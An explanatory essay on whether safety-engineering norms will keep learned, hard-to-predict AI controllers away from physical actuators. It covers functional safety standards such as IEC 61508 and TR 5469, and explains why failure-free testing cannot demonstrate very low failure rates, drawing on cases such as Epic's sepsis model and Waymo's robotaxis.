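# Safety engineering practice and the connection of unpredictable AI systems to physical actuators

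## Why would engineers be expected to keep unpredictable AI away from machinery?

Safety engineering studies how machines injure people and how designers can prevent it. Its methods developed around railways, chemical plants, aircraft and power stations, and most of them assume that someone can specify what a machine should do and then check that the machine does it. An AI system that learns its behaviour from data fits that assumption poorly. Companies still have reasons to let such systems control actuators, which are devices such as valves, motors, brakes and pumps that turn commands into physical action. Some writers expect the habits of safety engineering to keep AI away from actuators until there is good evidence that it is safe there, while others expect competition between companies to weaken those habits.

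### The control loop, and what changes when the controller is learned

Central heating is a familiar example of automatic control. A sensor measures the temperature of the room, and a controller, the thermostat, compares it with the temperature the householder has chosen. If the room is too cold, the controller sends a command to an actuator, the gas valve in the boiler. The valve opens, the burner heats the water, the room warms up, and the sensor registers the change. This cycle is a control loop, in which every action alters the next measurement, and it repeats without anybody's approval. An insulin pump or the cooling system of a chemical reactor can work the same way, but a wrong command from the controller would have much worse results.

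An ordinary thermostat follows a one-line rule, such as "open the valve below 19.5 degrees and close it above 20.5". An engineer can read the rule, work out what it will do at any temperature, and look for cases where it does harm. For example, if the sensor breaks and always reports 5 degrees, the heating never goes off. A learned controller has no such rule. Its designers give a program, often a neural network, many examples or practice runs, and a training procedure adjusts the program's parameters, of which there may be millions, until the results are good. A learned heating controller could use the weather forecast, the price of gas and the family's schedule, and it might well outperform the thermostat for most of the winter.

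People in this debate call such controllers unpredictable, meaning that nobody can say beforehand what they will do across all the inputs they might receive. The word is slightly misleading, because a trained network with fixed parameters will normally give the same output for the same input.

Part of the reason is that these systems have no complete specification. Engineers use machine learning mostly for jobs where they cannot write the rule themselves. Nobody can list every arrangement of pixels that shows a cyclist, so a car's designers train a network on many pictures of cyclists instead. Testers then have no document that defines the right output in every case. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, goes further in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), arguing that people cannot state an AI system's objective completely and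 correctly, though how far that applies to general-purpose AI is disputed.

An engineer can print out every parameter of an AI controller and still not know when it will open a valve, because its behaviour comes from how all the numbers combine, and usually no single number corresponds to a rule. Engineers learn how such a controller behaves mostly by running it and watching.

Tests can be a poor guide to how an AI system will behave when the conditions of use differ from those in which designers trained or tested it. This difference is called distribution shift, and hospitals offer a well-documented case. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital records software, released a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside researchers' results for the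 model ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 means that the model always ranks a patient who develops sepsis above one who does not. Some of that spread may come from how the researchers defined and counted cases. But Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran the 2018 model at four American health systems under a single definition of sepsis, and it still scored 0.65 at one and 0.84 at another.

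### Pinker's argument from safety culture

The psychologist Steven Pinker states the optimistic view plainly in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, his essay for the collection *Possible Minds* (2019). He is responding to the fear that an AI will pursue its goal too literally. In one of his examples, an AI controller told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. Pinker thinks such stories are self-refuting because they require designers who are gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. He adds that an AI could not act on the physical world unless humans built the robotic parts that connect it to the world and continued to cooperate.

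Around 1900, Western societies tolerated shocking numbers of deaths and mutilations in accidents at work, at home and in transport. Over the century they came to value human life more highly, and governments and engineers used accident statistics to introduce a series of regulations, devices and design changes. Pinker says death rates from such accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent, and often 99 percent, since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. Given that record, he finds it absurd to suppose that "engineers will hand total control of the physical world to untested machines".

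The percentages come from Pinker's earlier book, *Enlightenment Now*, but even his opponents draw on the general picture. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns against building superhuman AI. Part of its online supplement, *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated with Respect*, presents American air traffic control as a model of competence, with over 44,000 flights a day and about one fatal accident a year over two decades. The two sides disagree about whether that safety culture will carry over to AI.

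The mechanism Pinker describes matters more here than the size of the fall, because feedback from accident statistics requires accidents. Societies learned to make machines safe while people were already using them and being killed by them, and no such statistics exist yet for a new kind of controller. The record is therefore good evidence that engineers eventually make a technology safe, but weaker evidence that they hold it back until then. The argument also depends heavily on the word "untested". Someone can fully expect engineers to test learned controllers and still worry that a controller will pass its tests and then encounter a distribution shift.

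Russell replied to Pinker that Chernobyl and Fukushima were products of the same advanced safety culture. His better point is probably that a working safety culture consists of people who name possible failure modes and find ways to prevent them, so anyone who cites the culture as a reason to stop naming them has misunderstood how it works. The failure mode that concerns Russell is the usual way of building AI, in which a machine optimises a fixed objective set by humans. His reply weakens Pinker's forecast less than he seems to think, since complaints like his might be exactly what leads engineers to keep AI away from machinery.

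Pinker's 2019 description of AI as handling only narrow tasks that involve no stepwise reasoning is now dated. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) are sceptical of Google's demonstration but accept mounting evidence that AI agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. Pinker's argument from safety culture does not depend on AI being weak, though companies have more to gain from connecting more capable systems to machinery.

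### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from slow adoption

A later version of the optimistic view relies more on current practice than on history. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) distinguish the invention of an AI method from its adoption. They argue that adoption lags by decades in work where mistakes have serious consequences, and that safety is a major reason. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or the maltreatment of children. Most used decades-old statistical methods with a few handpicked variables. The more complex and less intelligible a model is, the harder it is to anticipate in testing all the conditions it will meet. Regulation often enforces this limit on adoption, and the essay mentions the US Food and Drug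 Administration's supervision of medical devices and the EU's AI Act.

Epic's sepsis tool looked accurate when the company validated it internally, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and swamped physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs recorded whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are the treatment for sepsis, so during validation its predictions relied partly on doctors having already responded to the condition.

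However, this example is poor evidence that safety concerns limit adoption. According to Wong and colleagues, the original model was a penalised logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical technique of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor present as the cautious choice, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it before outside researchers exposed its weaknesses. Epic released a more complex successor in 2022. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, although nobody had yet published an outside validation across several health systems. When Wong and colleagues did one, on 227,091 hospital visits, the new model beat the old one at every site. It also raised many false alarms. At a setting that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. So hospitals used the model widely before it was thoroughly tested, even though medicine has a reputation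 for strictness. However, the model only raises an alert, and a clinician decides what to do. Hospitals might have been slower to adopt a model that controlled an actuator.

Self-driving cars are a better example because they have actuators. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and driving better, but Narayanan and Kapoor say this took over two decades because safety limited how far each round could expand on the one before. They also compare four companies. Waymo, which has a reputation for conservative deployment, leads on safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was heading for closure when they wrote. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla, which critics accuse of using its customers as test subjects, faces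 lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, and the outcome is still open.

Narayanan and Kapoor believe that the better safety record caused the commercial success, but four companies are a small sample, and the outcome in their story depended heavily on an authority that could take a licence away. They partly acknowledge this, writing that races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common, including in steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation, and that such races stop once regulation makes companies bear the costs of their own accidents. They expect better results in transport, where investigators can usually trace a crash to a product, than in fields like social media, where blame is hard to assign. They do not cover military AI.

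### The argument from competition

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues for the opposite expectation, describing a gradual process that needs no reckless engineer. As AI systems become cheaper and more reliable than human labour, companies delegate more to them. People check the outputs carefully at first, but after months or years of finding nothing to correct, companies see the checking as wasted money and drop it. A company that refuses to go along loses to its rivals. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds that dependence on AI reinforces itself, because once AI sets the pace of operations, keeping up takes more AI, and switching it off becomes harder every year.

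Hendrycks presents this as a hypothetical story, "far from certain", about AI agents in business generally, not about valves or brakes specifically. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede a point that supports its central step. If a human must approve every action, most of the benefit of automation disappears, and either the human becomes a rubber stamp or the system loses out to a less safe competitor. Customers pay for autonomy, so a heating controller that needs the householder's approval for each adjustment is worth less than a thermostat.

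How quickly unpredictable AI is connected to machinery may depend more on the boldest companies than on the average one. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, accuses them of looking only at the most conservative adopters. Doctors began using chatbots while hospitals were still holding meetings about sepsis software, and the reply cites a finding that 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. But asking a chatbot a question does not connect it to machinery. The AI Futures Project grants that industrial uses face more barriers, especially where they require building robots or refitting factories, though it does not consider these barriers insurmountable.

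This concession narrows the disagreement a good deal. Someone has to buy the hardware, wire it up and sign for it, and a rule can govern each of those steps. Machines that already have computer-driven actuators, such as modern cars, are an exception because a new controller can arrive as a software update.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, dismisses slow adoption as a fact about institutions that reveals nothing about AI. That may be fair in an argument about how far AI will transform the world, but the dispute here is about how institutions behave, specifically whom they allow to connect which systems to machinery such as valves.

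### Three questions that evidence can settle

Both camps argue so generally that almost any event could count as evidence for either. It helps to ask more specific questions, such as whether safety norms cover AI controllers at all, whether they prevent people from connecting AI to machinery or only affect how they do it, and whether people follow them.

The safety norms that might cover an AI controller include standards, laws and certification, which differ in force. A standard is a document in which specialists set out agreed requirements, such as how reliably a boiler's gas valve must shut when the flame goes out. Following it is voluntary until a law refers to it, a customer writes it into a contract, or a court treats it as the measure of reasonable care. A law binds everyone it applies to, but it may require only a result, such as a boiler that is safe to use, and leave the technical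 detail to standards. In certification, a regulator or an independent body examines a particular product, such as one model of boiler, and approves it before anyone may sell or use it. One of these can cover a learned controller when the others do not. For example, a general product safety law might apply to the controller while the relevant standard, written with thermostats in mind, offers no method for assessing it.

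Safety norms could forbid learned controllers outright or allow them on conditions. For example, a rule could let an AI choose the temperature of the heating water within a fixed range, while a separate mechanical cut-out shuts off the gas if the boiler overheats. Either approach would count as safety culture, and Pinker's sentence about untested machines is compatible with both. But under the conditional approach, AI that nobody fully understands does run machinery, and safety then depends heavily on whether the conditions are right.

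Companies and engineers do not always follow safety rules, as Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests showed. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without validating them on their own patients, though their results suggest hospitals need that check. The type of regime also matters. Under certification, an outside body sees the evidence before the first machine goes on sale. Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product complies and the authority acts afterwards, so for some time the only people who know whether anyone ran the tests may be those who work for the maker.

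## What do functional safety standards demand of a controller, and do they allow AI?

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes it in seven parts, and the second edition came out in 2010. Some industries have their own versions, such as IEC 61511 for process plants and ISO 26262 for road vehicles. IEC 61508 does not ban AI from all but the least critical safety work, though engineers sometimes describe it that way. Its requirements are hard to meet with a neural network, but most of them apply to the systems that protect people from a machine, and far fewer to the controller that runs it.

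### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

A steel vessel that holds gas under pressure might have an ordinary controller that adjusts the inflow to keep the pressure steady. It might also have a separate safety system with its own pressure sensor, computer and shutdown valve, whose only purpose is to close that valve when the pressure gets too high. Closing the valve is a safety function, an action that puts or keeps a machine in a safe state when a given hazard arises.

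Engineers who follow IEC 61508 start with the hazards, the states of a system that can lead to harm. Here the hazard is excess pressure, which could burst the vessel. They then estimate the risk, which combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. Suppose faults in the ordinary controller would push the pressure past the limit about once in ten years, and each time the vessel would burst and kill someone. Suppose also that the company can tolerate at most one such burst in 50,000 years. These figures are invented, but the reasoning is typical.

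The best remedy is a design that removes the danger, such as a vessel strong enough for the highest pressure the pump can produce. If that is impractical, the engineers add protective devices such as the shutdown valve, and leave only the remaining risk to warnings and instructions. To reduce bursts from one in ten years to one in 50,000 years, the safety function must fail no more than once in every 5,000 times it is needed. In the table of four safety integrity levels (SILs), that figure falls within SIL 3.

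| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Engineers use the probability of failure on demand for a safety function that has to act no more than once a year, like the shutdown valve. They use the hourly failure rate for functions that act more often or all the time, such as one that keeps a robot arm below a safe speed while people are near it. At SIL 4, such a function must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours on average, which is over 11,000 years. The figures cover the whole chain from sensor through computer to valve, so a reliable computer cannot make up for a valve that sticks.

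Once the SIL is fixed, the engineers design the safety system and check their work at each stage against the requirements for that level. For hardware they do this largely by calculation, but software needs a different approach.

### Why software has to follow prescribed methods

A relay in the safety system may fail because its contacts wear out. Specialists call this a random hardware failure. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail this way, but engineers can calculate a failure rate from manufacturers' records of many relays. Two relays give better protection than one because they seldom wear out at the same moment.

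Software does not wear out. If a programmer typed 80 bar as the pressure limit instead of 8, the computer will leave the valve open every time the pressure climbs past 8, and so will a second computer running the same program. This is a systematic failure, which follows deterministically from a cause such as a design mistake. Only a change to the design, or to how people make, document or operate the system, will remove it. Engineers cannot look up the failure rate of a new program, and measuring it would take an impractical amount of testing for the stricter levels.

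The IEC's committee therefore prescribed ways of working instead. The standard's catalogue of techniques, printed in India as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety of Electrical/Electronic/Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Systems* (2009), includes measures for both kinds of failure. To control random hardware failures, engineers can let several channels vote or add a timer that detects a frozen processor. To avoid systematic failures, engineers are to manage the project properly, document it, and inspect the specification.

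The software tables in the third part of IEC 61508 grade each technique at each SIL as highly recommended, recommended, neither recommended nor discouraged, or not recommended. The techniques include design reviews, limits on programming constructs that make code hard to follow, and tests that run every branch of the program. A developer who omits a highly recommended technique has to justify the omission to an assessor. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a set of schedules for these assessments, is 98 pages long.

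A claim that software meets SIL 3 usually means that the developers used the methods for SIL 3, not that anyone measured how often the software fails. The belief that those methods make failures rare enough comes from experience with programs that people wrote line by line. The methods may not make failures as rare in a neural network.

Tests that run every branch are a good example. Ordinary code has many branches, such as "if the pressure is above 8 bar, close the valve", and tests that miss one might miss a serious mistake. A typical neural network has no such branches and performs much the same arithmetic on every input, so a few test inputs can run all of its code and reveal very little about how it will handle others.

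Tracing each piece of software back to a written requirement is also difficult. According to *desirable properties of software*, a guide to the standard's vocabulary by the chip maker Analog Devices, testing is complete when it has addressed every requirement in the design specification. A network that has to detect all pedestrians has no complete specification, so its developers would struggle to show that their testing was complete.

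### The entry on artificial intelligence

The supposed ban on AI comes from one row in the software tables. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an Analog Devices blog post, AI is not recommended above SIL 1, and there is no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) describes AI as previously forbidden in an industry whose systems come under IEC 61508.

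The row's full title is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". It appears in the table for software architecture, among techniques that help a running program cope with faults, such as error-detecting codes, retrying a failed operation and continuing with reduced functions. The committee was therefore probably discouraging people from using AI to repair a safety system's faults while it operates. The row does not mention the separate case of a learned controller that reads the pressure and decides whether to close the valve.

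Even for fault correction, where the technique is "not recommended", a developer may still use it after explaining the reasons during safety planning and getting the assessor's agreement.

Other standards have broader wording. The European railway software standard has a table entry for "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" as a whole. In *Railway Applications*, a draft amendment listed by iTeh Standards, the railway committee plans to explain that the table mainly concerns the architecture of safety-related functions and to encourage AI where it is safe. Some international functional safety standards explicitly forbid AI, according to the technical report on AI described in the next part of this section. So the claim about a ban may be true of some standards, though it is wrong about the general one.

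Still, the narrow reading does not help a developer much. André Steimers and Thomas Bömer, of a German institute for occupational safety, wrote in KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* that IEC 61508 contains no usable information on AI. Peter Ladkin, a specialist in safety-critical systems, points out in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024) that the standard's techniques also do not cope with software whose inner workings nobody can analyse. He adds that statistical methods could in theory fill the gap but remain controversial for safety software.

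Besides including steps that do not suit AI, existing functional safety standards leave out steps that it needs. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024), a webinar for automation engineers, listed what a company would have to add if it put AI inside a safety function. The company would have to prepare data, train and test the model, watch for changes in the incoming data, and decide when to retrain. The standards do not cover these phases. An assessor who has no accepted way to judge a neural network can hardly approve one at SIL 3, so in practice the standards may come close to banning AI inside a safety function.

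Designers may, however, treat the ordinary controller that adjusts the inflow of gas as outside the safety system, provided that the two are sufficiently separate and that the safety system can deal with the controller's failures. They may not claim a dangerous failure rate for this controller below one in 100,000 hours (about 11 years), and they need evidence for whatever rate they do claim. The software techniques for a SIL then do not apply to the controller. IEC 61508 therefore leaves room for a learned controller to run the vessel day to day, if the shutdown valve can be shown to handle, reliably enough, everything dangerous the controller might do.

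### How TR 5469 sorts uses of AI

In January 2024 the IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published their first joint guidance on this subject, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), usually known by its number, TR 5469. India has adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its scope includes three uses of AI:

- AI inside a safety function, such as a network that decides when a robot must stop;
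- AI that controls equipment while safety functions without AI protect people from it, like a learned controller for the gas vessel;
- AI as a tool for designing or developing safety functions.

In the webinar, Mary Ann Lundteigen, a Norwegian professor of safety systems, said AI could serve as a tool, for example by comparing a new hazard analysis with past ones or helping to classify equipment failures. She expected companies to put AI inside a safety function only in rare cases.

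The drafters also sort AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I AI using existing functional safety standards. A simple formula whose coefficients an engineer can read and check would qualify. For Class II, existing standards meet only some of the safety requirements, but developers can identify extra methods to meet the rest. For Class III, no known set of methods would reduce the risk enough. One product can contain several classes. The software library that does a network's arithmetic may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

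TR 5469 considers the AI's class together with its use. If designers have separated the AI from safety functions so thoroughly that it cannot affect them, existing standards suffice for every class, and the AI may even continue to learn during operation. If the AI forms part of a safety function, or can affect one indirectly, TR 5469 allows learning only during development in its table and offers no adequate method for Class III.

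The term "indirectly" covers a lot. TR 5469 gives the example of AI that changes how often a safety system has to act, and a learned controller for the gas vessel could easily do that. If the controller let the pressure rise past the limit every month instead of once in ten years, the shutdown valve would have to act 120 times as often, and a valve that fails once in 5,000 demands would no longer keep bursts as rare as the company wanted. TR 5469 asks for an appropriate set of requirements for such AI, even though it is outside the safety function.

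One worked example is a robot that carries materials around a warehouse. Cameras send pictures to a neural network, which estimates the distance to everything in view. Other software turns the estimates into a three-dimensional scene, checks whether anything is too close, and if so sends a stop command to the motor. This is the most critical use in the scheme because the network is part of a safety function and contributes to an automatic decision.

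Developers who follow the example list the properties the network should have, such as robustness to changes in the pictures and good performance in warehouses unlike those in the training data. They then look for methods and criteria for each property. For instance, to judge whether they can verify the network, they define what a correct output is, have an independent reviewer check the results, and decide beforehand when testing may stop. The drafters think such methods are available for every property and place the network in Class II.

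The example seems to reach its conclusion rather easily. It does not specify how many pictures are enough or what error rate is acceptable, so two competent teams could follow it and reach very different answers. Identifying a method for each property also does not by itself show that the methods together achieve SIL 2 or SIL 3. TR 5469 says that a system needs the same level of functional safety whether or not it uses AI, so calling a network Class II does not lower the target.

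Steimers and Bömer criticised the classes while the report was still in preparation. The classes depend only on whether a technology can comply with functional safety standards, yet the report was written because those standards did not deal with AI. Features that make a technology risky, such as the complexity of a deep network, do not affect its class. They also noted that the categories of use do not account for how dangerous the whole system is, so a network that stops a slow trolley gets the same rating as one that stops a train.

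TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers only guidance and sets no requirements, but it could have more influence than that suggests. Ladkin notes that courts and other organisations treat IEC documents as evidence of good professional practice, whether or not they contain requirements. Thor Myklebust, a Norwegian researcher who works on the standards, said in the webinar that certification bodies would probably come to "require" technical reports of this kind. Lecture slides from the University of Bremen warn software students that engineers who deliberately disregard the applicable standards may be personally liable.

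### Ladkin's objection about feedback

Ladkin argues that the drafters had the wrong kind of machine in mind. In the wording he quotes, an AI system consists of a model that contains knowledge and an algorithm that uses it to produce something such as a prediction. He calls the model an oracle because the rest of the system asks it questions and receives answers. Software that takes a medical scan and reports whether it looks normal fits this description.

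A controller in a feedback loop does not fit a question-and-answer model, because its output affects what the sensors measure next. One of Ladkin's examples is a modified F-15 fighter that NASA flew in the early 2000s, in which a neural network adjusted the flight commands so that a pilot could fly normally after the aircraft lost some of its control surfaces.

Ladkin also objects to comparing the algorithm to a software library. A library contains little knowledge of the application, and engineers can check it with existing methods. In the aircraft, the algorithm would correspond to the controller itself, which contains the neural network and could cause a crash by issuing a wrong command. He concludes that publishing TR 5469 will not settle how to make adaptive controllers safe.

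If a network that keeps a car in its lane steers slightly too far to the left, the next camera picture shows the road from a slightly unfamiliar angle, and the network may do worse with that picture than with the last. Its own mistakes can therefore cause a distribution shift, unlike those of software that reads medical scans, where misreading one scan doesn't affect the next. Engineers who test the network only on stored pictures will not see this shift.

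Part of the objection seems to concern a draft. Ladkin quotes the two components as "an algorithm and a model", but in the published text they are a model and its parameters. For a neural network, these are the network's structure and the numbers that training produces, which also fairly describes a learned controller. The text now compares only the structure, without the numbers, to a software library. Ladkin also acknowledges that a prediction was just one example of an output.

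The rest of his criticism still applies, and the published report partly supports it. TR 5469 acknowledges in a note that its diagram of an AI system omits feedback loops for systems that change the real-world situation. Both of its worked applications involve perception. In one, a network interprets pictures from a car's cameras, and the example excludes the planning of the car's movements and the commands to its steering and brakes. In the other, the warehouse robot's network estimates distances, and ordinary software decides whether to stop. TR 5469 offers general advice for a company that wants a network to operate a valve, but no example of a network doing anything similar.

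### From guidance to requirements

ISO and the IEC are now preparing a successor with requirements, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440. It covers the same three uses of AI. The first part will contain the requirements. Developers are to apply them together with the relevant functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a page on the project by DIN, the German standards body. The second part will give guidance, and the third will give examples. The specification will apply to all types of AI, with specific details on machine learning, according to BSI, the British standards body.

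Work on the requirements began no later than May 2024, when ISO/IEC registered the project. The part with the examples was still a committee draft in spring 2026, and its voting and comment period closed on 11 April, according to the project record for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. A committee draft can change considerably before publication.

The IEC is also revising IEC 61508, which Myklebust described in 2024 as somewhat outdated. KAN's article, from before TR 5469 was finished, said the revision was not meant to cover AI. The drafters of TR 5469 later noted that the row on AI fault correction was under review for future editions, in line with the work of the committee on AI. Both statements can be true, because the IEC could correct or remove the row that people cite as a ban and leave the requirements for learned controllers to TS 22440.

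Large companies have considerable influence over this work. Myklebust told the webinar that leadership of the committees had passed from consultants to big firms, and that the convenor of the group behind TR 5469 came from NVIDIA, whose processors run many neural networks. That gives the group expertise it needs, though NVIDIA would also benefit from requirements that its customers can meet. It will be worth checking whether the examples in the third part of TS 22440 include a network that sends commands to an actuator, since developers and assessors are likely to copy them.

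## Can testing prove that a learned controller is safe enough?

The software methods in IEC 61508 may not make failures rare enough in a neural network. An alternative is to run the controller for a long time and count the failures. This works well if the acceptable failure rate is fairly high, but at the rates that the stricter safety integrity levels require, the test could take thousands of years.

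### How long a test without failures has to last

Suppose a learned controller keeps a robot arm at a safe speed while people are nearby, and it fails dangerously at a constant average rate of λ times per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without a dangerous failure is e^(−λT). A controller that fails once in 1,000 hours on average therefore has a 37 percent chance of passing a 1,000-hour test, so passing that test proves little. Its chance of passing a 3,000-hour test is 5 percent.

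Testers can use this in reverse. They choose the highest failure rate they would accept, λ, and run the controller until one that bad would almost certainly have failed. For a confidence of C, the probability e^(−λT) must be no more than 1 − C, so the test has to last

T = −ln(1 − C) / λ

For 95 percent confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, and the test takes 3/λ hours.

For a function that operates continuously, the upper limit of SIL 3 is a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Demonstrating this rate takes 30 million hours of testing without a failure, which is about 3,400 years on one robot or 3.4 years on a thousand. A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a figure used for airliners, takes 3 billion hours. If the controller fails once during the test, the required test time rises from 3/λ to about 4.7/λ, where λ is the target failure rate, even if nobody changes the controller afterwards.

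Functions that act only occasionally need much less testing. The shutdown system on the gas vessel was allowed to fail once in 5,000 demands, so 15,000 demands without a failure would be enough. A team could plausibly run its software through that many realistic pressure surges on a test rig.

### The case against testing alone

Two papers from 1993 concluded that testing ordinary software cannot feasibly show that it meets the very low failure rates required for life-critical use. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a computer that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, testers running one copy would wait over a million years, on average, for a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

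Each time a program fails, programmers fix the bug and the failure rate drops, so some hoped that testers could fit a curve to the improvement and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, tried this on data from six programs. In one program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to under 0.1 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years, because the bugs that remain longest rarely cause a failure.

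Another hope was to have several teams write the same program independently and let the versions vote. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together much more often than they would by chance. Some inputs are hard for everyone. Neural networks probably fail together too, since a cyclist half hidden by a van is difficult for any of them, and developers often train them on similar pictures.

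Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give a simple rule for predicting reliability from failure-free operation. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and then watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that it will run for another t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). A program that has run for a thousand hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another thousand. They conclude that engineers who built software with an extremely low failure rate would not know they had done so until people had used it for a very long time.

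### Miles instead of hours

Cars have an easier standard to meet, because people usually compare them with human drivers, who crash fairly often. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied the same reasoning to road deaths. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that they started from a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and found that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they match it. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. According to the blog Driverless Future, they should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. Counting crashes raises the distance to about 290 million miles.

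The test is also very hard to pass. A car exactly as safe as the average human driver would average three deaths over 275 million miles, so it has only a 5 percent chance of finishing with none. A car with a tenth of the human death rate would pass about three times in four. Testers need much more driving if they want to allow for some deaths and still show a modest improvement. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND estimate of 5 billion miles to show a 20 percent improvement, though it criticises the statistical approximation behind such estimates as inaccurate when crashes are few.

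### What changes when the controller is learned

All these calculations assume that the test resembles actual use. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that the test cases must be statistically representative, and that nobody knew how to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another. Distribution shift makes this problem worse for learned controllers.

Waymo's driverless taxis, whose software relies heavily on machine learning, are a recent example. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271 million miles in five metropolitan areas, but the company's excellent crash figures cover only surface streets. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that in November California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned them from freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept driving into active construction zones. Waymo then paused freeway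 rides nationwide, according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) counts eleven closed-lane incidents in the company's recall filing, none of which caused a collision or injury. The episode suggests that even a very long record on city streets is little evidence of how the taxis will handle closed freeway lanes, though it doesn't show that Waymo crashes more than humans on freeways.

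The calculations also assume that the controller stays the same. Strictly speaking, a test result applies only to the version tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted fix can introduce a worse fault, and that only another long run without failures can restore full confidence. In a conventional program, engineers can sometimes show that a change to one part does not affect the others. Retraining a network, however, may alter all of its parameters at once, so there may be no unchanged part to rely on.

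Waymo has to update its software anyway. In May 2026 a police officer directing traffic by hand stopped one of its taxis. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and the taxi moved forward and collided with another vehicle. According to AutoSpies, Waymo sent out a correction between mid-September and early November, and the recall covered 4,488 vehicles. Waymo says it drives over 4 million miles a week, so a single version would have to stay in service for about 16 months to accumulate 275 million miles.

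### Simulation, prior evidence and proof

Simulation could supply many of the missing hours. Butler and Finelli accepted the principle. Testers could reach the airliner target in about 16 days if a system made only one decision a month and each decision took a tenth of a second to check. A flight controller makes ten or more decisions a second, so this method would save no time there. Computing is far cheaper now than in 1993, and a company can run thousands of virtual robots at once, so the number of hours is less of an obstacle than it was.

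The harder problem is that a simulated test measures how often the controller fails in the simulator. If the simulator's designers never thought of an officer disappearing behind a passing lorry, a billion simulated hours may not include that situation. Waymo reports that it reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids many mistakes that kill people today. But the sample includes only situations in which humans crashed, so it can't show how often the software would crash where a human would not.

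Engineers may also have evidence from before the test, such as the developer's record, and a Bayesian analysis lets them combine it with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini prefer this approach but show that it helps little when the target is strict. Someone who wants even odds that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but will test it for only a thousand, must essentially hold that belief before the test begins.

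A development method's good record does not justify such a belief either. If the method has succeeded in all n previous projects, and the observer had no opinion beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of falling short. The formula applies only if the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure the similarity of two pieces of software. Measuring the similarity of two trained networks seems at least as hard.

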